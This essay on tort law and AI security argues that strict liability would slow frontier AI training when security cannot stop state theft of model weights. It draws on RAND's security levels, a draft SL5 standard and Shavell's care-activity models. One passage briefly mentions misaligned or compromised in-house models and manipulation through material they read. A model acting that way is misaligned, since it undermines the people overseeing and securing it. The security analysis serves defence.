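# Liability as a Brake on Frontier AI When Security Cannot Stop State Attackers

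## Care, activity and the harm done with a stolen model

Accident law determines who pays when one person's activity injures another. Companies that train the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models pose an unusual problem for it, because a foreign government may steal a model and use the copy to hurt people with no connection to the company or that government.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into an American AI company's network and copies one of its best models. The next winter, the service uses the copy to find flaws in the software that controls a regional power grid, and shuts the grid down for nine days. Hospital patients die, factories stand idle and pipes burst. Most of the victims never bought anything from the company. They cannot collect damages from the government that attacked them, so they sue the company.

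The case is hypothetical, but its elements are realistic. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reported that AI companies have begun to recruit from US intelligence agencies to protect against foreign spies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times account of security reviews at these two leading developers, which concluded that their systems were highly vulnerable to state attackers. War on the Rocks (2025), an American national security outlet, warned that a breach could expose Americans to attacks on anything from financial markets to critical infrastructure.

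### What the thief takes

Training a model means running huge amounts of data through a program and adjusting billions of numbers until the program's output is good. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the learned parameters of trained models and notes that, unlike know-how, they form a discrete digital object that a company can isolate.

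The weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of expensive computing time, data and improvements in method. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief pays none of this. According to RAND, the thief also needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated that the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or a piece of one), and said a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

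Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. When customers reach a model through the developer's own service, the developer can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it can do none of this when the model runs on a thief's machines.

The company also cannot get the model back. The thief can make unlimited copies and keep them where no American court or engineer can reach them, and fixing the security flaw that allowed the theft does nothing about those copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Some of the danger may fade as defenders acquire better tools, but the developer cannot end it.

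Copying a model's weights differs from distillation, in which someone puts a very large number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes such campaigns, which involved billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. Distillation gives the copier a new model with some of the original's abilities, through ordinary access using accounts and resellers. The liability argument here concerns the copying of weights.

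### Whose loss it is

A company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling access, but it loses exclusivity. How much money it loses depends on what the thief does. A rival firm could use the weights to undercut the company's prices or study its methods. An intelligence service that keeps the copy secret and uses it only for its own operations might cost the company almost nothing in sales while seriously harming the people it targets.

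*Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a teaching text from the Berkman Klein Center, gives the example of a homeowner whose chimney has a one in a hundred chance of setting fire to his own roof, which would cost him $10,000. His expected loss is $100, so he will buy an $80 device that catches the sparks, even if no law requires it. If the wind instead carries the sparks to his neighbour's roof, the device is worth just as much, but he has no selfish reason to buy it unless he has to pay for the neighbour's fire.

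The theft of an AI company's model can harm both the company and outsiders. The company therefore has a commercial reason to guard its weights and would spend money on security under any legal rule. RAND notes that this commercial motive has always existed, but that possible risks to national security also give the wider public a stake, which may call for more protection than the company would buy for its own sake. The larger the share of the harm that falls on outsiders, the less the company's self-interest can be relied on to protect them.

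### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already covers AI developers. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer may therefore have to pay for physical injury or property damage if it was careless in developing or releasing a model, or in storing it, which is the relevant activity in a case of theft.

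Under negligence, the usual rule, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists judge whether a precaution is reasonable by comparing its cost with the expected loss. In the fireplace example, where the expected loss is $100, an owner is negligent for doing without the $80 device but not for doing without a $200 one. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to only a few activities, including blasting, transporting nuclear materials and keeping wild animals.

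In the power grid case, the choice of liability rule could decide the suit. Under negligence, the victims would have to show that the company failed to take a precaution it should have taken. If a determined state broke in despite sound security, the company would owe nothing under negligence but would owe compensation under strict liability.

Strict liability generally does not make people more careful than negligence does. A homeowner who must pay for every fire on his neighbour's roof still has no reason to spend $200 to avoid an expected bill of $100. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2002) shows that the two rules lead to the same precautions if courts set the standard of reasonable care correctly and can see whether the injurer met it.

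The second condition often fails. Shavell (2018) gives the example of texting at the wheel. Under negligence, drivers may keep texting if they expect that nobody could prove it. Strict liability gives them a reason to stop, because they pay for the harm they cause whether or not anyone can prove they were texting. AI companies also have habits that are hard to prove, such as whether engineers follow the access rules late at night before a release. Strict liability might improve these habits, but it is unclear whether the improvement would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

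### How carefully one drives, and how far

The larger difference between the two rules involves the distinction between care and activity, which *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains using drivers and pedestrians. The number of pedestrians a driver can expect to hit depends on how carefully she drives and how many miles she drives. Her speed and her attention to the road are part of her care level, which is how much precaution she takes each time she engages in the activity. The miles she drives are her activity level, which is how much she engages in it.

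Careful drivers still have accidents, such as when a child runs out between parked cars or a patch of ice lies just past a bend. Under negligence, the careful driver does not pay for these accidents, since she did nothing wrong. When she decides whether to make another trip, she therefore weighs the petrol and her time against the pleasure or use of the trip, and leaves out the small extra chance that somebody will end up in hospital. In Shavell's example, she will go for a drive on a mere whim. Under strict liability, she also counts the compensation she can expect to pay for each trip, and she will stay at home when the trip is not worth that much to her.

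Courts hardly ever find someone negligent for driving too much, though in principle they could. Shavell suggests that this is because they lack the information. To decide how many miles were too many, a judge would have to know what each trip was worth to the driver and how many trips she made in the months before the accident. It is far easier to establish how fast she was driving at the moment of the collision and how fast she should have been driving. Negligence therefore governs how people drive but not how much they drive.

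When the injurer is a business, liability affects the level of activity through prices. Shavell illustrates this by supposing that his drivers are taxi drivers. If they take due care and so never pay for the pedestrians they injure, competition keeps fares down to the cost of running the cab, and passengers take more rides than they would if fares also covered the injuries. If the drivers are strictly liable, fares rise by the expected cost of the accidents. People then take fewer taxis and fewer pedestrians are hurt, even though the drivers are no more careful than before.

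This matters little for most everyday activities. Someone who mows lawns with ordinary care puts hardly anyone at risk, so mowing a few more makes little difference. It matters for activities like blasting, which remain seriously dangerous even after the crew has taken every sensible precaution.

### The same distinction for AI models

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its care level is its security, meaning how few people can access the weights, how it vets them, and how well it separates the machines that hold the weights from the rest of its network. Its activity level is how many frontier models it trains and keeps, how capable they are, and how long it keeps them. A company can lower its activity without shutting down, for example by training a less capable model, delaying a training run, or deleting the weights of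 a model it no longer sells.

The comparison with driving is loose in places. Some decisions, such as storing the weights at two sites instead of twenty, could count as either care or activity. Shavell also assumes, for simplicity, that accidents rise in proportion to activity, so that twice the miles mean twice the injuries. But the harm from stolen models probably depends more on their capability than on their number. An intelligence service that already holds a company's best model gains little by stealing a nearly identical one, whereas a single model with a dangerous new ability could change what the service can do.

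The central argument starts from a claim about security that needs its own evidence. A top-tier state attacker, meaning one of the most capable national cyber and intelligence services treating the theft as a top priority, will probably get the weights whatever the developer spends, so extra care does little. The harm done with the stolen copy falls mainly on other people, so a developer that pays only for its own losses will ignore most of it. If the law makes the developer pay for that harm, it cannot lower the bill much by buying more security, but it can still change how much it trains and keeps. Liability therefore works through the amount of activity, much as a tax on frontier models would.

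The situation is like a road where careful driving hardly reduces accidents. Making drivers pay for the accidents would not make them drive better, but some would take the train instead.

Only strict liability slows developers down, at least as long as courts consider how carefully a developer acted and not how much frontier AI it develops. Under negligence, a developer with reasonable security would pay nothing if a state broke in and stole its model, so the threat of liability would give it no reason to slow down.

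*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which takes nuclear power as its model for AI, makes a similar observation but draws nearly the opposite lesson. It recommends holding frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause, but capping that liability, partly because liability of around $200 billion is unlikely to make developers any more careful and will simply reduce their activity. The paper counts the lost activity as a cost because frontier AI may also bring large benefits to people who do not pay for them, but someone who thinks companies train and keep too many dangerous models would want that reduction.

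The argument applies mainly to state attackers that security cannot stop. Criminal gangs and weaker governments also want model weights, and good security can keep many of them out, so liability for the harm they would cause gives developers a reason to invest in it. Developers will often use the same measures against all of these attackers, so a strict liability rule would usually increase care somewhat as well as reduce activity. The rule acts more as a brake on training when security does less to stop the strongest attackers and when those attackers account for more of the expected harm.

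### Why the developer is the defendant

The thief is the obvious party to sue, but victims of the power cut would struggle to collect from the government that caused it. If they could, the case for making the developer pay would be much weaker, and the cost would fall on the party that chose to do the damage. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts cannot hear a suit against a foreign state unless one of the Act's exceptions applies, and spying from abroad fits those exceptions badly. Victims who did win a judgment would still have to find assets to seize, because a government that denies the theft will not pay voluntarily. Much of what states own abroad, such as embassy buildings and central bank reserves, is legally protected. The officers who carried out the operation are protected by the state that ordered it.

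That leaves the developer, which has assets in the United States, is subject to US courts, and decides whether there will be a model to steal. It can take damages into account before it starts its next training run, while a foreign service is unlikely to give much thought to damages it will never pay.

The argument assumes that courts would not treat the theft as an "intervening cause", a later act by someone else that ends the first party's responsibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts now tend to treat a third party's misuse this way when it was unforeseeable. The argument also assumes that victims can prove the theft, the harm and the link between them.

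## How far security spending can stop a state from stealing a model

The argument for liability as a brake depends on the claim that a top-tier state attacker will probably get a model's weights however much the developer spends on security. The strongest version of that claim is that no precaution can work. Two much weaker versions are that none works at a price a company would pay, and that none works yet.

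### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most people who discuss the security of model weights use terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and security staff at frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Some exploit software flaws, and others involve suppliers, buildings or employees. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through an employee.

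The researchers also sorted attackers into five classes, according to the resources behind an operation, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Modern commercial software, multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
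| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to the weights, constant monitoring, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, staff with experience of intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

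RAND defines Security Level 5 (SL5) more cautiously than the lower levels. It describes systems at the lower levels as likely to thwart the attackers each level is meant to stop, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. A company that met every SL5 requirement would still have no guarantee of stopping such an operation.

In 2024, RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. It also judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the measures RAND listed for SL5 did not exist yet, although it had left out any that needed novel research or might prove infeasible.

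The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The pessimists can point to a long record of breaches. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the victims. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by the head of the nonprofit Palisade Research, who previously worked on security at Anthropic, adds the thefts of F-35 fighter plans and 22 million US government personnel records. Chinese attackers reached the F-35 plans partly through less secure contractors. The US government had strong reasons to protect the information in both cases and failed.

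Each additional attack also costs a state less than a simple price list would suggest because, according to RAND, states develop tools once and reuse them in many operations. According to the Palisade talk, advanced states can break into almost any target, but each use of a valuable tool risks exposing it, so they have to choose their targets. Better security can lead a state to choose another target, but it helps less when the model is what the state most wants.

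A determined state can also keep trying. RAND estimates how feasible each kind of attack is for a single operation, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each of ten independent attempts has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If the company halves the chance per attempt to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 65%. To bring the overall chance below 10%, the company would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 1%. Moderate improvements therefore reduce the risk, but a persistent attacker will probably still get in.

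### A draft standard for the top level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives the most detailed account of what SL5 would involve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose participants include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The document is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

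The draft is designed around an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use a state's infrastructure and the access that its services have built up over decades.

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. That is less ambitious than having every frontier model at SL5 by then. A company could prepare for years and then put off activation, because that is when much of the disruption to its work would start.

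At SL5 the weights would sit on an air-gapped network, with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. The network could link several sites, but each room with access to it would have to meet construction rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities. These rules ban wireless devices and require shielding against stray electronic signals.

Within this network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that each occupy a single facility. Only software that the company had tested and cryptographically signed could run there. Researchers could still experiment with unreviewed code in confined areas elsewhere in the network.

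Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. This would slow theft because frontier models occupy terabytes of storage, while the answers they produce are short. The draft does not set a rate, but at 50 kilobytes per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 15 months to copy out. The limit would work even if nobody noticed the intruder, provided the weights were much larger than the data that had to leave for legitimate reasons. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about this measure, with some considering it extremely useful and nearly harmless to ordinary work, and others considering it ineffective and very damaging.

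The draft sorts staff into five tiers by access. People in the top tiers would go through interviews and reference checks, and those with direct custody of the weights would face intensive monitoring and new checks every 13 months. At least two authorised people would have to be in the secure rooms at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against a state attacker, or whether it needs the powers and information of a government. They are also unsure whether the breakthroughs will come that are needed to detect adversarial data, which is material designed to corrupt or mislead a model. Developers take in huge amounts of outside data, and the best available methods cannot reliably detect such material from a sophisticated attacker. The draft requires companies to quarantine and screen incoming data and to invest in better detection.

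They also do not know whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites against a state. In an appendix, they ask whether chips with the required security features will be available in time. Current chips do not meet the requirements, and manufacturers have to build such features into their designs years before a developer can use them.

The draft is therefore a plan for a system nobody has built. It is evidence that experienced security engineers think SL5 is worth attempting, which counts against the view that defence is hopeless, but only a working system that had withstood serious attacks could show they are right.

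### What the strongest security would cost

The draft's security measures would also slow research. When a company spreads one training run over several sites, the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. The draft would ban direct network connections between enclaves at different sites, and staff would have to carry any transfer above the speed limit on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make geographically distributed training infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative, in which sites train separately and exchange updates by physical delivery once a day.

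SL5 could also reduce sales. The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 network, so a developer that sells access to a model over the internet could not put it behind the air gap and keep selling access in the usual way. The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to fully automating AI research, which increasingly gets value from a model by using it inside the company. RAND made an exception to complete isolation for models in commercial use, and called for more research on how to serve customers at SL5. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open problem whether developers could keep running models to answer requests at all.

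An air gap is a precaution, but it also stops the company from doing much of what it built the model to do, so it is hard to separate taking more care from reducing activity.

Ordinary government security methods would create further problems. Thiergart warned in her talk that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry. She said that strict compartmentalisation, which limits people to the information their tasks require, would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Many technical staff are not US citizens and would be hard to replace, and few leading engineers want to move to a remote data centre. The draft's private vetting scheme is partly meant to avoid these problems.

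There is very little published evidence on the financial cost. The draft standard gives no estimate. In the Palisade talk, the speaker guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but said the figure was not well calibrated. He made the guess before RAND published its full report. Budgets have grown since then, so fixed costs such as secure buildings and chip design may now take up a smaller share. The cost of losing distributed training may take up a larger share, because larger training runs are harder to fit on one site.

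Even a much smaller share would matter in a competitive industry, because if only one company paid for SL5, it would have less to spend on training than its rivals.

### Whether companies could do it alone

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda written by people at the AI security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, estimates that private investment could get developers to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three years. SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies, because it needs measures "far beyond what private firms can provide". A company cannot run a counterintelligence service, for example, or give a site the legal protections that cover classified work.

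The agenda drew on five initial interviews, a workshop of 14 experts and effort scores from seven more, but only to choose and rank its priorities. Individual authors then wrote the sections, relying partly on their own knowledge and experience. The five-year estimate is therefore an informed judgement that the workshop did not test.

Some of those people have a financial interest in the subject. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessments to frontier developers and governments, and two of them are co-founders who hold equity. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if others adopt the paper's recommendations, including the one for public-private partnerships on security. Another author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND gave these disclosures to its independent reviewers and asked them to look for any influence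 on the results. Although a security company has reason to emphasise how much work remains, it has little reason to call that work futile.

The main sources are also less independent of one another than they look. Some of the same people wrote RAND's 2024 report and the 2026 agenda, and the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND. Their shared view that SL5 is difficult but achievable with government help is therefore closer to one school of thought than to three separate findings.

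They do differ on timing. Five years from 2026 is 2031, two or three years after the Task Force's target. Part of the gap may exist because the Task Force aims for the ability to switch to SL5 rather than for SL5 in operation, but six months of activation would not account for all of it.

### Where developers stand now

Leading developers are still well short of the top of RAND's security scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times account of the two companies' security reviews, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both at or just below level 3. EconoTimes reports the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. At either rating, the companies can keep out many criminals but cannot reliably stop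 skilled hackers working for a government.

This evidence comes from anonymous sources and covers only two companies, but it fits earlier estimates. The Palisade speaker guessed in February 2024 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some were far behind. Informal guesses are a poor basis for measuring a trend, but they suggest that security improved slowly over almost three years while models became much more capable.

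They also suggest that developers can still buy useful security. If Gekker and colleagues are right, a company at SL3 could reach SL4 with its own money within a few years and then resist many routine state operations.

### What is known about theft

The public evidence that states try to steal models is stronger than the evidence that they succeed. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. Their paper also cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including chip designs, to benefit China. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, describes a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how its AI systems worked, but does not link it to a state.

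In a warning about distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that extracted abilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped this, because distillation needs only the models' answers.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. According to RAND, most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model for its own use would also want to keep the theft secret.

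### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI could make the weights easier or harder to protect, and it is not clear which. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of Linux, a widely used operating system. Models have since become far better at finding such flaws, and both attackers and defenders can use them.

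Gekker and colleagues describe AI tools that help attackers find flaws faster, deceive more people and leave defenders less time to react. AI-written code may also spread new flaws faster than people can review the code, and by early 2026 AI was producing about half of Google's new code. AI can also help defenders check code, detect unusual network behaviour and rewrite old programs in safer languages. The authors treat tilting the balance towards defenders as a goal not yet reached, and do not measure which side is ahead.

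Frontier developers have a clear advantage because they can use their strongest models before anyone else. If they find a flaw first and fix it everywhere, no attacker can use it against them. But finding and fixing software flaws addresses only part of RAND's list. It does not reveal whether an employee is working for a foreign service or a supplier has tampered with a chip.

AI systems working inside the company also give attackers a new target. The draft standard treats a compromised or misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and attackers may be able to manipulate a model through the outside material it reads. AI may therefore make the company as a whole harder to defend, even if it makes the software easier to defend.

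### Three versions of the premise

The evidence does not show that every precaution would fail against a state. Some of RAND's experts came close to that view, and states have often beaten expensive defences, but those defences were not SL5 systems. A company could make theft very hard by locking the only copy of the weights in a guarded vault with no network connection. It is harder to protect a model that people are using.

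The claim that no precaution works at a price a company would pay has more support, at least for SL5, which would probably slow research and reduce sales while mostly benefiting others. But liability would raise the price a company would pay by increasing its expected loss. In the same way, a homeowner who refuses to spend $200 to avoid an expected loss of $100 would spend it to avoid an expected loss of $1,000. However much developers were charged, though, they still couldn't buy a government's vetting powers or counterintelligence work unless the government chose to provide them.

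The best-supported claim is that no precaution can yet stop a state from stealing a model. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not possible, the 2026 draft still depends on chips and detection methods that do not exist, and the two developers in the Financial Times report are about two levels short. This could change around 2029 on the Task Force's schedule, or after 2031 on Gekker and colleagues' schedule, but both dates assume that companies and governments start preparing now. Until then, a developer that spends heavily on secure buildings and chip design is mostly protecting the models it will hold several years from now, while its current models remain exposed.

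## What liability does when precautions have little effect

For now, spending more on security only slightly lowers the risk that a top-tier state attacker will steal a developer's models. The economics of accidents predicts fairly precisely what liability does in that situation.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives a numerical example of a careful driver who drives too much under negligence. Proper care costs her $50 a trip, and each trip still causes $70 of expected harm to other people, so she should make only trips she values at more than $120. Under negligence she also makes trips she values at $60 or $100, because she ignores the $70. That $70 is the residual risk, meaning the expected harm that remains after she takes every precaution worth its cost.

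### Care and activity in symbols

Shavell's 1980 article begins with one-sided accidents, in which only the injurer can affect the risk. His examples include a plane crashing into a house and a burst water main flooding a basement. Most victims of an attack with a stolen model have similarly little control over the risk. A grid operator can improve its own software, but a hospital patient can do nothing about the grid or the developer's security.

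Let x be the amount the injurer spends on care for each unit of activity, p(x) the probability that a unit causes harm, and h the size of the harm. More care lowers p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The injurer carries out a units of activity and gets a private benefit of b(a), which grows more slowly as a rises. For a developer, one unit might be one frontier model, trained and kept. If nobody else benefits, the activity's net value to society is:

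b(a) − a × [x + p(x)h]

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, finds the best outcome in two steps. The best level of care, x*, makes x + p(x)h as small as possible. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The best level of activity, a*, is the point where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs society. If b′(a) is the benefit of one more unit, then:

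b′(a*) = x* + p(x*)h

Without liability, the injurer gains nothing from care and spends nothing on it. It expands its activity until one more unit would bring it no added benefit, where b′(a) = 0.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both the care and the harm. Its profit then equals the net value to society, so it chooses the socially optimal x* and a*.

Suppose a negligence rule requires care of x*. An injurer that spends x* owes nothing, so it has no reason to spend more. If it spends less, it must pay for the harm, and its total cost per unit is x + p(x)h. That is at least x* + p(x*)h, which exceeds the x* it would pay by complying. The injurer therefore takes the right amount of care, but it engages in too much activity, expanding until b′(a) = x* because it does not pay for the residual risk p(x*)h.

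On these assumptions, Shavell ranks strict liability above negligence, and negligence above no liability. He leaves out the cost of lawsuits and assumes that injurers can pay, but a developer may be unable to pay after a catastrophe.

### When the risk hardly responds to spending

Now suppose that p does not depend on how much the injurer spends on care. Care is then a waste of money, so x* is zero. Everybody meets a standard of zero, so nobody can be negligent, and the negligence rule has the same effect as no liability. Under strict liability the injurer also spends nothing on care, but it stops expanding its activity when b′(a) = ph. A tax of ph on each unit would have the same effect on activity.

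Real security has at least some effect. Let d be the largest reduction in the probability of harm that any amount of care can achieve. Care then prevents at most dh of expected harm, so a sensible developer spends at most dh on it. Under strict liability, the developer still faces an expected charge of at least (p(0) − d)h, where p(0) is the probability of harm with no care. Suppose there is a 20% chance that states would steal an unprotected model, the best security cuts that by two percentage points, and a theft causes $20 billion of harm. Liability could then make the developer spend at most $0.4 billion on keeping states out, and the developer would still face an expected charge of at least $3.6 billion.

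Strict liability has an advantage over negligence when courts overlook some precautions. Most of that advantage disappears if precautions in general do little to stop a state, because the overlooked ones also do little. The two rules then differ only in how much activity they allow.

### Five possible models

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A developer could train five models, worth $12 billion, $8 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion to it. Each theft causes $20 billion of harm to outsiders. The developer chooses between no security, standard security and top security, with these results for each model:

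| Security | Cost ($ billion) | Chance of theft by states | Chance of theft by criminals | Expected harm ($ billion) | Total cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 10% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Standard | 0.2 | 20% | 1% | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Top | 2.0 | 18% | 1% | 3.8 | 5.8 |

For simplicity, the expected harm calculation adds the two probabilities, which slightly overstates the chance of at least one theft. With no security, for example, that chance would be 28% rather than 30% if the two risks were independent.

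Standard security has the lowest total cost. It does nothing against states, but it prevents $1.8 billion of expected harm from criminals for $0.2 billion. Upgrading to top security would cost another $1.8 billion and prevent only $0.4 billion of harm.

| Rule | Security chosen | Models trained | Value to the developer ($ billion) | Security and expected harm ($ billion) | Net social value ($ billion) |
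|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 5 | 29 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| Negligence | Standard | 5 | 29 | 22.0 | 7.0 |
| Strict liability | Standard | 3 | 25 | 13.2 | 11.8 |

Under negligence, the developer buys standard security and then owes nothing. Each model costs it $0.2 billion, so all five are profitable. Under strict liability, each model costs it $4.4 billion, so it gives up the two worth $3 billion and $1 billion. Strict liability leaves society $4.8 billion better off, because those two models would have cost society that much more than they were worth.

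Each remaining model is as easy to steal as before, so total expected harm falls from $21 billion to $12.6 billion only because there are fewer models. Of the expected charge of $4.2 billion per model, $4 billion comes from thefts by states, which standard security does nothing to prevent.

The no-liability row leaves out the developer's own losses from a theft. If each theft cost it more than about $2.2 billion in lost business, the developer would buy standard security even without liability. The negligence rule would then change nothing, since the developer would already be taking due care.

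Under negligence, courts could try to reduce activity by requiring precautions that cost more than they are worth. Shavell's 1980 article shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best standard of due care is somewhat above x*, partly because expensive precautions make the activity less attractive. But when precautions do little, most of the money is wasted. If courts required top security in the example, the developer would comply and drop only the $1 billion model, and net social value would fall from $7 billion to $4.8 billion. Requiring the developer to spend just over $1 billion per model would also stop that model. Even if the extra spending prevented no thefts, net social value would be about $7.2 billion, slightly better than under ordinary negligence but far below the $11.8 billion under strict liability.

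Courts could also split the residual loss between developer and victims. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) argue that, other things being equal, the loss should fall on whoever would lose least by reducing their activity. They favour sharing the loss when one side's activity is both riskier and more valuable than the other's. Sharing is useful because it leads both sides to cut back, and people who depend on a power grid cannot easily do so. This weakens the case for sharing, even though frontier AI may be both riskier and more valuable than whatever most victims were doing when the harm occurred. If the developer in the example paid only half the residual loss, each model would cost it $2.3 billion. It would train a fourth model, and net social value would fall to $10.4 billion.

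### When better security becomes worth buying

In this example, raising the liability charge by increasing the harm ends training before it leads the developer to buy top security. The weak version of top security, which cuts theft by states only from 20% to 18%, becomes worth its extra cost once the harm exceeds $90 billion. But once the harm passes about $56 billion, even the most valuable model costs more than it is worth under standard security, so a strictly liable developer trains nothing.

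A more effective defence changes the result. Suppose top security still costs $2 billion but cuts the chance of theft by states to 5%. The total chance of theft falls to 6%, which lowers the expected harm to $1.2 billion and the total cost per model to $3.2 billion. Top security then has the lowest total cost, so courts that set due care correctly would require it.

Both rules now lead the developer to spend ten times as much on security per model as before. Under strict liability it still trains three models, but total expected harm falls from $12.6 billion to $3.6 billion, and net social value rises to $15.4 billion. Under negligence it trains four models, because the required security makes the $1 billion model unprofitable, and net social value is $15.2 billion. The advantage of strict liability shrinks from $4.8 billion to $0.2 billion because there is little residual risk left for the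 developer to pay for.

If a theft would cause $20 billion of harm, top security is worth buying as long as it cuts the chance of theft by states to below 11%, so it need not be nearly perfect. The case for treating liability as a tax on frontier models therefore depends on how much the best available security reduces that chance, and it could weaken long before that security became reliable.

Expensive due care can also reduce activity in ways lawmakers may not want. Gilo and Guttel (2009) argue in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* that injurers may deliberately limit their activity under negligence so that the law does not require costly precautions. If courts demanded top security only above a certain level of capability, a developer might train a model just below that level, even if a more capable, well-protected model would be worth more to society.

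### When one break-in exposes every model

The example treats each model as a separate risk, but an intruder who gets into a developer's network may be able to copy everything on it. In his 2005 paper, Shavell says his basic conclusions still hold when care costs and expected harm do not rise in proportion to activity. Strict liability then charges the injurer for the expected harm that each extra unit of activity adds. An extra model on the same network could add close to no expected harm, so the extra charge could be close to zero.

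Suppose all five models share one network, protected by one set of standard security measures that costs $0.2 billion. A single theft takes all of them and causes $20 billion of harm in total. The developer's expected cost is $4.2 billion whether it keeps one model or five. Dropping the least valuable model would lose $1 billion and save nothing, so strict liability no longer leads the developer to keep fewer models. Keeping all five is also best for society, with a net value of $24.6 billion.

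The developer can still reduce the charge by keeping a less dangerous set of models on its network, or by keeping them there for less time, which gives a state fewer chances to steal them. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of stealing a model each year if nobody has stolen it yet. The chance that the first theft happens in the second year is 80% of 20%, or 16%, and in the third year it is 12.8%. If the theft would cause $20 billion in harm, the expected charge is $4 billion for the first year, $3.2 billion for the second and $2.6 billion for the third.

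Frontier models also lose value as newer ones replace them. If this model earns $7 billion in its first year, $3.5 billion in its second and $2 billion in its third, a strictly liable developer deletes it after two years. Under negligence, the developer keeps it as long as it earns more than it costs to secure.

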